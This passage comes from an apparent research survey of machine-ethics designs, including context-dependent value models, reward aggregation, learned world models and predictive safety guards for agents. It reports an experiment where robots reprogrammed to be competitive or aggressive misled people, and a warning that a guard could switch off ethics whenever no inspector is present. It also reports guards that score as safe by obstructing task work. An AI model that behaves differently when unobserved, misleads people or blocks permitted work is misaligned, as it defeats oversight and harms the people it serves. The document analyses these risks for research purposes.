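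*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out a limit of methods that work with averages. Suppose one agent breaks a norm once in every episode, while another breaks it ten times in one episode out of ten and never in the other nine. With a penalty of 10 for each violation, both lose an average of 10 per episode, and their averages would be equal under any other fixed weight. A designer who thinks ten violations in a single episode are worse has to score each episode with a non-linear formula before averaging. This limit matters in tasks where the agent can't avoid every violation. It doesn't undermine the Public Civility Game result, because an average of zero violations means there were none.

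Designers can also delay combining the rewards. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each objective its own reward to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes finding all the policies that would be best under some way of combining the rewards, instead of fixing the weights in advance. People could then choose a policy by comparing what each one does, which is easier than judging whether 7.1 is the right weight.

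### Changing the values of a finished robot

Someone may be able to replace a robot's values, however it got them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested what could happen as a result, using two NAO robots, one of which played a person in a guessing game. The person had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward and which a penalty, but the other robot knew. In its ethical version, that robot predicted where the person was heading and pointed out the correct button if they were going the wrong way.

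Vanderelst and Winfield then changed only how the robot valued the outcomes it predicted, leaving its options and its method of prediction the same. One change made the robot competitive, so it sought the reward for itself and ignored the person. Another made it aggressive, so it directed the person to the wrong button even though it gained nothing.

The experiment ran only a few trials of each version, and the proxy always followed the robot's advice, whereas a person would probably stop after being misled a few times. Still, it shows that a robot with an accurate model of what people want and how they will react can use it to harm them as well as to help them.

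A robot could be required to verify its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that regulation and legislation are needed. The check might still stop an owner from tampering with a robot, but it would offer little protection against a manufacturer that controlled the server.

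They also claim that, without such laws, developing ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse. This claim goes further than the experiment supports. Engineers already build models of human movement so that robots can avoid people, and someone who wanted a harmful robot could start from those models.

### Accountability, inspection and missing interests

| Source of the values | Who is accountable | Can people inspect the values? | Who may be left out |
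|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Designer or manufacturer | Yes, if the manufacturer discloses them | Anyone the designers did not consult |
| Users | User, and manufacturer for the range of settings | The setting, but not always the rule that applies it | Bystanders, visitors and other patients |
| Ethicists' cases | Shared between ethicists and developers | Yes, including the cases behind each condition | People who live with the decisions, if only ethicists judge the cases |
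| Rewards | Whoever designs the rewards | The rewards and weights, but learned behaviour needs testing | Anyone whose harm carries no penalty |

Vanderelst and Winfield insist that responsibility always lies with people, since robots are tools. When several people contribute, it is harder to say which of them is responsible. In the Andersons' example, the robot notifies the overseer if a dose has a considerable benefit but not if it has a small one. An investigator could trace that distinction to the ethicist's cases, but the result for a particular patient would depend on whoever rated the medicine's benefit, perhaps a doctor who had never seen the rule.

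When a patient cannot speak for themselves, Poulsen and Burmeister's robot may take the patient's values from a guardian, who might rank safety or convenience higher than the patient would. Poulsen and Burmeister also note that dementia can change a person's values as it progresses. A priority list cannot determine whether the robot should then follow the patient's present wishes or earlier ones, so somebody has to make that decision.

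## Adapting the values to a changing context

Dementia may change a person's values over years, but what people want from a machine can also change within a day. The residents of a house need light in the evening but not once they are asleep, so the utility of being able to see should be lower at midnight than at eight o'clock. For the JUNO agent, people describe in advance how the values differ between contexts, and the agent detects which context it is in. A system that understood why people want light could work out these differences for itself, but Dennis and colleagues, who built JUNO, did not expect that of the ethical reasoners available in 2021.

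### What can change

When the facts change, as at nightfall or in a fire, the agent must update its beliefs, but its values and its model of causes stay the same. When the causal links change, an action no longer has its usual effect. If a bulb fails, for example, the switch produces no light. When the values change, the same outcome becomes better or worse. Light that the residents wanted an hour ago starts to disturb them when they go to bed.

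Whether a change of context alters the facts or the values is partly a modelling choice. In a HERA model, a designer could leave the values alone and define a new consequence, "useful light := can see ∧ ¬night", with a utility of 10. Bedtime would then change only the facts. This works for one exception, but a resident reading in bed would need a second and a night-time burglar alarm a third. Reviewers would then have to look for the system's values among its causal mechanisms, whereas separate value updates for each context keep them in one place.

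### Guard formulas and updates

Dennis and colleagues distinguish situations from contexts. A situation is a particular time and place with its own people and circumstances, while a context is a class of similar situations where the same ethical encoding applies. They describe each context with a context specification, a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard formula φ is a logical condition that is true when the agent is in the context. The update function f takes an ethical encoding and returns the version suited to that context. For example, a specification might pair the guard "night" with an update that sets the utility of seeing to 0.

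JUNO repeats six steps:

1. **Perceive.** It adds what its sensors report to its beliefs and drops earlier perceptions that no longer hold.
2. **Infer.** Rules add further beliefs, such as an obligation to do something later.
3. **Update the model.** It goes back to a default model and applies the update for every context whose guard is true.
4. **Judge.** It builds a HERA model from the result, asks HERA which actions are permissible and selects one. If there are none, it does nothing.
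5. **Act.**
6. **Clean up.** It removes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as an obligation it has just met.

An update can change utilities, change whether a consequence is good or bad for someone, and add goals or background facts, but it cannot change the mechanisms. JUNO could therefore handle the broken bulb only if the designer had already included the bulb's condition in a mechanism, for example "lights on := switch on ∧ bulb works".

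Step 3 has to return to the default model because updates add goals and facts but never remove them. Otherwise, the fact that people can see, which the daytime context adds, would remain in the model after dark, and the agent would have no reason to turn on the lights.

Several contexts can apply at once, so Dennis and colleagues require the updates to be consistent, which keeps their order from affecting the result. If two guards can be true together, their updates must agree wherever both set the same utility or the same effect on a person. Suppose the night context sets the utility of seeing to 0, and a designer thinking about escape routes sets it to 20 in the fire context. These updates are inconsistent because fires can happen at night. The designer could narrow the first guard to "night ∧ ¬fire", but the number of such repairs can grow quickly, because ten independent conditions can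 combine in 1,024 ways.

The test does not cover goals, which JUNO adds together. Two contexts could pass the test and still give the agent goals it cannot achieve at the same time.

### Lights by day, in the evening and at night

In JUNO's default model for a smart home, being safe has a utility of 50, being able to see has a utility of 10 and using electricity has a utility of −1. The day context adds the fact that people can see. The night context lowers the utility of seeing to 0, gives being awake a utility of −1 and records that being awake is bad for the residents. In the evening neither context's guard is true, so the default values apply.

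The table shows the totals for a utilitarian agent, assuming that there is no fire and that a light at night wakes the residents.

| Context | Lights on | Lights off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 | 50 + 10 = 60 | Off |
| Evening | 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 | 50 | On |
| Night | 50 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 48 | 50 | Off |

The lights stay off by day because people can see without them, and at night because the agent's values change. The night values would still let the agent respond to a fire. An evacuation that needs the lights and wakes everyone scores 48, whereas leaving people asleep in danger scores 0. Dennis and colleagues also proved by model checking that JUNO evacuates the house whenever it believes there is a fire.

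### The games console

The same home has a games console, which keeps noisy children quiet. When a parent is watching television, the context adds a goal (that the parent can watch), a fact (that the parent wants to) and some utility for quiet children. A second context does the same for a parent who is wrapping Christmas presents. In the default model, the children benefit from the wrapping but not from the parent watching television.

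If the children are noisy and there is no fire, the utilitarian agent switches on the console whether the parent wants to wrap presents or watch television. An agent that follows Kant's rule does so only for the presents. In both cases, the console gets the children playing, which keeps them quiet and lets the parent get on with the activity. The children are therefore part of the means, so the rule requires that they also benefit from one of the goals. They benefit from the wrapped presents but not from the parent watching television, so the Kantian agent refuses to switch on the console for television even in the evening, when the children are allowed screen time.

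This refusal is odd, because the model also includes the fact that the children enjoy playing in the evening. Their enjoyment doesn't count because it is not on the list of system goals. If a designer added "the children are playing" to that list, the console would achieve a goal that benefits them, and the Kantian agent would switch it on for the sake of the television too. The verdict therefore depends on that list as much as on Kant's principle.

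Kant's rule can only forbid actions. On an evening when the children are quiet, the agent is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights, because the rule permits both. Dennis and colleagues therefore have the Kantian reasoner remove options first and the utilitarian reasoner choose among the rest.

An earlier version of the case, by Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, treats video games as bad for the child. The home can switch on the console, switch it on and remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing. Three principles pick three different options:

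- Utilitarianism favours the console alone, because the mother will then watch her favourite show, which is worth more than wrapping.
- Kant's rule favours the console with the reminder, because the child benefits from the wrapping.
- Double effect favours doing nothing, because the other options use a harm to the child as a means.

If the parents come to think that the games are good for the child, the objection under double effect disappears, but JUNO's version of Kant's rule would still forbid the console alone. That rule protects anyone the means affect, for better or worse, and the child gains nothing from the goal, which is the mother's television. The same change in values can therefore alter one agent's behaviour but not another's.

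The people in the house can also influence which context applies. The utilitarian agent switches on the console because the children are noisy, so children who want to play have a reason to make noise.

### The house that would not evacuate

An agent can detect the context correctly, have values that look sensible and still fail. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a version of the smart home that followed double effect. Having the lights on had a utility of −1 because it used resources, and people being safe had a utility of 10. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights to find their way out. Having the lights on was therefore a bad consequence that served as a means to a good one. Double effect forbids this, so the house did not evacuate them.

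The developers had not expected this. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that asking stakeholders to approve a system's values is not enough. Someone could read and agree with every line of this model without foreseeing the result.

They now lean towards treating resource use as a further effect of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the evacuation. That change is not quite enough for the simplified model they publish, because double effect also requires an intended consequence with positive utility. The model lists only two intended consequences, people leaving the house and the lights being on, and neither has positive utility. The designer would therefore also have to list people's safety. If the designer added safety without reclassifying resource use, the house would evacuate people by day, when nobody needs the lights, but refuse after dark, and a daytime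 fire drill would not reveal the fault.

A context update is another way to fix this. JUNO's fire context already removes a small default penalty for leaving the house, and it could remove the penalty for the lights in the same way. But the designer would have to remember to do this for every other emergency, such as a gas leak.

### Letting the more specific context win

Requiring contexts to agree makes exceptions awkward to write, since each new exception may require changes to older guards. *CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, allows contexts to disagree, and the more specific one takes precedence. Each context has a set of conditions and lists which parts to add to the value model, and which to remove, when all the conditions hold. One context is more specific than another if it has all the other's conditions and at least one more.

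One example is a garden sprinkler that serves two values, keeping the garden watered and saving water. By default, watering comes first. Suppose a designer adds a "drought" context that puts saving water first, and a "drought and seedlings" context that puts watering first again. When there are seedlings in a drought, both contexts apply and the second takes precedence, so the designer does not have to edit the first.

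The rule does not help when neither context contains the other. If the designer had written "drought" and "seedlings" as separate contexts with opposite priorities, the operation that combines contexts would be undefined, and someone would still have to decide what the sprinkler should do. Specificity is also an imperfect guide to importance. A context for "fire" has fewer conditions than one for "fire, night and a parent watching television", but the television should not affect the evacuation.

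Unlike JUNO's updates, a context in this system can directly change the causal links between an option and its outcomes. In a "rain" context, for example, leaving the sprinkler off could lead to a watered garden and no water use, which would satisfy both values.

### Values that change while agents learn

JUNO can act on new values in the same cycle because it recalculates its verdicts from the model every cycle. An agent that learns by trial and error has to learn which actions satisfy the new values. Chaput, Duval and colleagues studied this in a simulated energy network where each learning agent manages a building's energy. Separate judging agents, each responsible for one moral value, evaluate the learners' actions using explicit rules. Their judgements become the learners' rewards, so a designer can change the values by adding, removing or rewriting a judge.

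*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a thesis chapter, describes how to turn moral judgments into a reward. Each judge classes every part of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule, for example, buying more than 100 watts counts against environmental sustainability. A judge's score is the number of moral parts divided by the total number of moral and immoral parts, and the reward is the average of the judges' scores. If one judge finds one moral part and no immoral ones, and another finds one moral and two immoral, their scores are 1 and 1/3 and the reward is 2/3.

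In one set of runs, the learners started with a judge for affordability alone, and judges for environmental sustainability, inclusiveness and security of supply joined at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. In another set, all four judges were active at first, and three left at those same steps. In a version where judges weighed arguments for and against each action, the learners scored above 0.9 in every scenario. With the simpler rules, they scored nearly 1 when judged on affordability alone or security of supply alone, but about 0.5 when judged on inclusiveness alone.

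These scores summarise whole runs, so they do not show how long the learners kept following the old values after each change. That delay matters much more for a home that should react to nightfall than for a network adapting to a slow shift in what society expects, which is the kind of change the chapter addresses. The changes in these runs also happened at fixed times, so the learners never had to recognise a context themselves.

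Averaging gives scores of 1.0 and 0.2 the same reward as two scores of 0.6. Another method tested in the chapter uses the lowest score as the reward. This stops a learner from neglecting one value, but if that value is impossible to satisfy, the learner gets no feedback on the others. A third method picks one judge's score at random, favouring low scores. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, it would pick 0.1 in 75% of cases.

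The arguments have activation conditions, which work much like guards. The chapter describes a hypothetical learner that hoards energy to earn praise by giving it away later. A designer could cancel the praise by adding an argument that is active only if the learner hoarded energy at the previous step.

### Contexts nobody foresaw

All these designs require someone to anticipate the contexts. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin instead have the agent ask the user for contexts as the need arises. The user first sets a minimum for each moral value, as a share of the best theoretically possible result. The user can also set alternatives, such as at least 60% for both ecology and well-being, or 80% for ecology and only 50% for well-being. If an action meets the minimums, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent treats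 the situation as a dilemma and shows the user the options.

The user then chooses an action and defines a context by setting upper and lower bounds on what the agent observes, such as the charge in the building's battery. When a later dilemma falls within those bounds, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking the user.

In a simulation of 10,000 steps, the user defined 42 contexts, most of them near the start. The number of future dilemmas not covered by any context fell sharply within the first 50 steps. Removing inferior and near-identical options left an average of four actions to choose from, out of 45. One of the researchers played the user, and the team acknowledges that studies with non-experts are needed.

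The agent asks for help only if something it measures falls outside every known context. If a resident falls ill and the agent has no information about anyone's health, its observations still fit a known context, so it keeps favouring affordability over warmth and doesn't ask. It also stores an action for each context but not the reason for it, so the user's answer doesn't help it with the next unfamiliar dilemma.

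*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes another way to fill gaps, since experts can hardly write rules for every situation an ethical code covers. When the system's evaluating agent has no rule for a case, a learning module creates one from interactions with customers. Like the energy agent, the system can detect a missing rule but not an existing rule that fits badly.

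Some recent methods learn part of this information from behaviour. The 2025 planner mentioned earlier, whose order of priorities varies with the situation, infers the context of each state from examples of expert behaviour. In 2026, Billhardt and colleagues proposed algorithms that learn the value systems of different users. These algorithms account for differences between users, but not for changes in one person's values with the circumstances.

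### Checking values from outside

The Glass Box approach (Aler Tubella, 2019) checks whether a system complies with its values and leaves the choice of actions to the system. In the first stage, people decide what each value means in a given context. Fairness in recruitment, for example, could mean equal access to resources or equal opportunities, and the two can require different actions. People then write the chosen meaning as norms that a monitor can test. In the second stage, the monitor compares the system's inputs and outputs with those norms, so it can check a neural network as well as a set of rules.

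Such a monitor could report that a system is fair under one interpretation and unfair under another. It could also detect an agent applying values meant for a different context, but only if it had its own information about the context. A monitor that relied on the same faulty clock as JUNO would not detect JUNO's mistake.

### When the agent gets the context wrong

JUNO treats anything missing from its beliefs as false. So if a smoke alarm fails, the agent concludes there is no fire and never applies the fire context. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis lists how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning as one of the field's open questions.

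A guard is either true or false, so JUNO cannot represent uncertainty about its context. In the lighting example, mistaking evening for night leaves people in the dark and loses 9 units of utility (59 − 50), while mistaking night for evening wakes them and loses only 2 (50 − 48). If the two sets of utilities are on the same scale, an uncertain agent should turn on the lights whenever the probability of evening exceeds 2/11 (about 18%). JUNO would apply the night values as soon as the guard "night" was true, even if the evidence for it was poor.

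False beliefs can also make the consistency test unreliable. A designer might give the same outcome different utilities in the day and night contexts because the two never overlap. If a faulty sensor then made both guards true, the result would depend on which update JUNO applied last.

The specifications can also contain mistakes, especially if users change them or the system learns them while it is running. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system should test its new values against standard scenarios and alert someone if the values conflict with standard ethics. These tests would catch a change that stopped the house from evacuating people, as long as the scenarios included a fire after dark.

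Dennis and colleagues warn that a designer could also use the technique to make a system behave unethically in chosen contexts. For instance, a manufacturer could write a guard that is true only when no inspector is present. An inspector with access to the encoding could read that guard, but would have much more trouble finding the same condition in a learned model.

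## Learned models as predictors of consequences

A designer who builds a simulator or a causal model by hand has to think of every hazard beforehand. The robot at the hole could predict a fall only because someone had entered the hole's position. A world model instead learns from data to predict what follows from an action. Some robots use world models that learn from camera images and records of the robot's movements. A language model can also serve as a world model by describing the likely outcome of an action in words.

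Such a model can cover consequences that few designers would think to write down. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, imagine a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke, without foreseeing that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill and spread it. A causal model would need mechanisms for wind, paper and spills to predict this, whereas a language model has been trained on text about all three.

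### One cycle with a language model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In their example, an agent has to get a software project running and proposes changing the computer's system-wide version of Python. This solves the immediate problem but breaks other programs that depend on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the operating system. The guard works as follows:

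1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
2. For each one, a language model receives a description of the screen, the task, the current plan, the latest steps and a list of written safety policies. It predicts the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, both in words.
3. The same model lists the policies that the outcome would violate and explains why. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
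4. If any candidate's risk is no higher than a threshold, the agent chooses among those candidates and acts. Otherwise it receives the explanations, revises its plan and proposes new actions, up to a maximum number of attempts.

This is the loop of a consequence engine, except that the model forecasts the overall long-term result without simulating the intermediate states, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step prediction unreliable. Forecast and judgement are also less separate than in the Bristol robots. The model's input includes the policies when it predicts, so its forecast may depend on what they mention.

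Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6% on two sets of tests, and task performance up to 21.4% better than with guards that do not predict. The second figure comes from tests in which attackers hid instructions in web pages. The team classes all these attacks as short-term risks, so the figure is weak evidence of long-range foresight.

### How far ahead the predictions hold

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested short-range and long-range prediction on websites and desktop software. In the short-range test, a language model was given a screen and an action and had to pick the real next screen from two similar ones. In the long-range test, it wrote a plan for a whole task, and another language model compared the plan with the correct procedure.

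| Model | Next screen | Whole procedure | Whole procedure, with tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% |

Errors should accumulate over a long forecast. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts ten steps in a row correctly only about 60% of the time. But the table does not measure this accumulation, because guessing would score 50% on the first test and almost nothing on the second.

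The models' plans improved greatly when they could look up tutorials (last column), which suggests that they mainly lacked knowledge of the particular software. But the correct procedures also came from tutorials, so the test was close to an open-book exam. Tutorials helped less when agents carried out real tasks, with relative gains of at most 23.4%. These models are now well behind the best, but a robot in an unfamiliar home would face the same lack of local knowledge and would have no tutorial for that home.

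Newer models also have trouble predicting distant risks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave seven models recorded tasks and asked them to predict violations up to six actions ahead. Several detected a much smaller share of the risks beyond the first action, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that never predicts danger is right 95% of the time.

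### Predicting the effect of a different action

A robot's world model can predict the future well and still be a poor guide to choosing between actions. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a test for this. They change an action slightly and compare the change in outcome that the model predicts, Δ̂, with the change that really follows, Δ:

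AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

Suppose pushing a cube a little harder moves it 4 cm farther, but the model predicts only 1 cm. The error is the 3 cm difference divided by the actual 4 cm, or 0.75. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicted the same outcome whatever the robot did would score 1.

Gaggar and colleagues retrained only the part of an existing world model that predicts what happens next. They trained three versions, each on 100,000 recorded interactions: one on movements spread evenly over the workspace, one on expert demonstrations, and one on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The evenly spread data gave the worst results. The other two versions predicted the state of the world about equally well, but the version trained on noisy demonstrations was better at predicting the effects of changed actions, by about 16% when the robot pushed a cube and about 48%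 when it inserted a peg.

A consequence engine compares actions, so it needs to predict what each one would cause. A model trained only on expert demonstrations can do well by learning what usually happens when an expert is in control, but it has little basis for predicting what happens if the robot suddenly steps into someone's path. The evidence so far comes from two simulated tasks, and Gaggar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how closely their measure tracks the quality of a robot's plans.

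### Foresight or a reminder?

When a language model predicts the outcomes of its own actions, the prediction may add no information that the model didn't already have. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulated household described in text. They collected 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each, and used planning software to calculate which action was best. A language model was given a note about each action and rated the action, and only the note varied. The table shows how often the model gave the best action the highest rating.

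| Note about each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True outcome, without newly visible objects | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Reversed outcome (success shown as failure and vice versa) | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

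The models used the notes, since reversed outcomes made their choices worse. But their own predictions helped no more than filler text. In one case, Llama-8B stood at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed. It rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin, where it already was, at 6.82. It predicted that the second action would lead to arriving at the bin and finding the CD. This prediction raised the action's rating to 7.47, so the model chose the pointless move. When it read the true outcome, that nothing happens, the rating fell to 5.04.

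The row for true outcomes overstates what a better predictor could achieve, because those outcomes include what is inside closed cupboards. The row above it gives a fairer upper limit. With perfect knowledge of what each action does, the two larger models would have improved by only about 2.5 percentage points.

Predictions improved success over whole tasks. Qwen-27B completed 81.3% of 134 tasks when it rated actions without notes, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with true outcomes. Yet when it followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that only recalled what it had seen earlier raised its success to 87.3%, two-thirds of the gain from its predictions. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions worked mostly as reminders. Gemma-31B gained less from its predictions, which raised its success from 70.9%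 to 76.9%, and it reached 77.6% when it took its first choice without rating any alternatives.

Using one language model as both agent and ethical layer is risky, because a model that overlooks a hazard when it chooses an action will probably overlook it again when it predicts the outcome. A separate predictor with better knowledge is more promising. In Chen and Chen's experiments, Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when it read predictions written by Qwen-27B, but they measured success at household chores, not avoidance of harm.

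### Agents that ignore good predictions

Even a perfect simulator does not help an agent that uses it badly. Qian and colleagues let nine vision-language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks included finding a way across ice, navigating rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. Access to the copy lowered the average success rate of six models by 4 to 8 percentage points and left one unchanged. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by 1 and 2 points.

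GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Common failures included repeating the same actions and planning repeatedly without making progress. Forcing the models to simulate before acting made results even worse. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several options and compare them, instead of using the simulator to confirm a single guess. The Bristol engines already did this, since their designers had hard-coded both the comparison and when to simulate.

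Zhao and colleagues tested optional and compulsory risk checks with newer models, though not the strongest available in November 2026. When an agent could choose whether to consult a language model about risks, its safety score in digital office work changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. They then made the check compulsory and blocked any action that failed it. The table compares results without prediction to results with the compulsory check.

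| Model | Safety score, office work | Task completion, office work | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check made all four models safer in office work but only one safer in simulated household tasks, which are closer to what a robot does. It also multiplied the text the models had to process by about six in office work and three in household tasks.

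Some of the improvement in the office did not come from foresight. When the researchers replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a guard can score well just by obstructing it. By that standard, the robot that stands still at the hole would look safe. Even when a separate test environment showed the true result of each proposed action, Qwen scored 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions, because violations still occurred later in the task.

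A model can also predict the consequences correctly and then choose on other grounds. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tests models on 285 scenes in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy girl plays in ankle-deep water beside a submerged camera, and a robot must choose which to deal with first. With little time to reason, GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of its answers, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 47%. None of the human raters did, but the scenes were selected partly because reviewers preferred to deal with the object first.

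Misjudged risks do not fully explain these choices. The team selected eight scenes because models often put the person or animal first in them. In these scenes, Qwen3.5-27B always ranked the risks correctly when it had time to reason, yet it still put the person or animal first 58% of the time. Adding a general rule that people and animals come before property to the models' reasoning made this choice 19 to 38 percentage points more common. Reminders of the facts made it less common by at most about 5 points.

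Moving the girl first is not necessarily wrong, since a robot that ranked human safety strictly above property would also do so if it lowered her risk at all. But Li and colleagues show that a model's choice need not follow from a correct forecast in its reasoning, so an engineer who read only the forecast could predict the wrong action.

### A risk score for robot arms

One response is to let a learned model estimate the risk and leave the decision to a fixed threshold. The governor for robot arms by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut works this way. It computes its risk score from p(unsafe), its language model's estimate of the probability that a task is unsafe:

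risk = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − highest probability) + 0.2 × variance of the probabilities

The second term is meant to add caution when the model is unsure. If the model predicts a 50% chance that a task is unsafe, the risk is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4.

With only two classes, safe and unsafe, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so all three terms of the formula depend on p(unsafe). Their total always rises with p(unsafe), so a threshold on the risk has the same effect as a threshold on p(unsafe) alone. The variance term also counteracts the second term, since the variance is greatest when the model is certain.

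The classifier missed about a third of the unacceptable examples and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. During training, its error fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on new ones, a sign that it was memorising the training data.

The governor also does not predict consequences. It scores only the wording of a task, so an instruction to move a knife to the left of the table gets the same score whether or not someone's hand is there. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut intend it to supplement ordinary safety controls that sense such hazards, and it can be useful in that role.

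### Do rewards build in consequentialism?

Other designers want explicit moral reasons to guide the learned parts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* argues for this on the grounds that teaching ethics through rewards assumes that numbers capture everything that matters morally. That assumption suits consequentialism but excludes any theory that can't be restated in consequentialist terms, and philosophers dispute whether all theories can be. The robot also resolves moral conflicts by comparing total rewards, without anyone openly deciding how they should be resolved. For example, it would push one person into a river to save several if doing so had a higher total than not pushing.

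The thesis instead proposes an agent that learns reasons. For example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If someone is in the water, the robot has a reason to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it has a reason not to push them off. A "moral judge", in this case a program, corrects the robot after each mistake, and the robot learns from these corrections that rescue takes priority. Separate learned components then carry out the rescue or keep the robot from pushing anyone.

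In the main test, a person on the bridge blocked the way to someone who was drowning. The reason-based robot rescued the drowning person every time, but always pushed the person on the bridge into the water on the way. A robot trained with moral rewards waited for the bridge to clear, then rescued the drowning person without pushing anyone.

The thesis defends its robot by arguing that the reward-trained robot had overfitted to a simulation in which there was always time to wait. Where people drown faster, the reward-trained robot might wait too long. The thesis adds that such a robot might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a difference that probably has no moral importance.

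A consequentialist can reasonably reply that a decent rescuer would want to know whether there is time to wait. The reward-trained robot went wrong because it had practised in only one kind of river, which its designers could correct with more varied training. Sudden changes in behaviour are also less worrying than they look, because a robot that maximises expected value switches between options when they are almost equally good, so either choice near that point loses little. The reason-based robot avoids such changes only because it ignores probabilities altogether. The thesis concedes that the robot should be able to take probabilities into account, and that strict priorities can lead to disaster. Designers can also penalise the act of pushing itself, so rewards need not depend only on outcomes.

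This reply does not defend every use of rewards. If all moral concerns are added into one reward, the objection succeeds, because enough lives would outweigh any fixed penalty for pushing someone, as in the footbridge case. The objection is much weaker against designs that keep a prohibition as a separate constraint, or against agents that use reasons but also consider what will happen.

### GRACE: reasons first, predictions second

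*GRACE* develops the reason-based approach into a design that can wrap around almost any agent, including a language model. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide each decision between three modules:

- The moral module applies explicit reasons to the situation and lists the kinds of action that are permissible.
- The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action that serves its task and belongs to one of those kinds.
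- The guard checks that the specific action really does belong to a permitted kind, and blocks it if not.

A person or committee, the "moral advisor", corrects the reasons case by case.

Their example is an AI therapist. It starts with two reasons, that sensitive information should stay private and that the patient's wishes should be followed. The second takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the privacy reason applies, so the system protects the patient's location and does nothing. The advisor objects and adds a third reason, that foreseeable self-harm should be reported. This reason takes priority over privacy.

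The patient then sends the same message but asks the system not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following the patient's wish, and neither has priority. The moral module permits both, and the decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. If it chooses to report the danger and proposes a phone call, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

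Unlike Arkin's governor, the moral module can require a rescue as well as forbid harm. Anyone can also read its reasons and challenge them. But when the reasons conflict and nobody has ranked them, the learned module, which is the part least open to inspection, makes the hardest moral choice. The advisor can add a ranking, but probably only after the system has faced the case. The third reason also depends on a prediction, because it applies only if the system infers from the patient's message that self-harm is foreseeable.

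Two early implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, show that the approach can work. Jahn and colleagues have not yet tested how much the moral module slows the agent down, how reliably the whole system follows its reasons, or whether real advisors can correct it.

### Breadth and inspection

Learned models can take raw images or ordinary language as input, so nobody has to list the relevant facts in advance. They can also predict kinds of harm that physical simulation handles badly, such as a breach of privacy or a deleted log that makes a later audit impossible.

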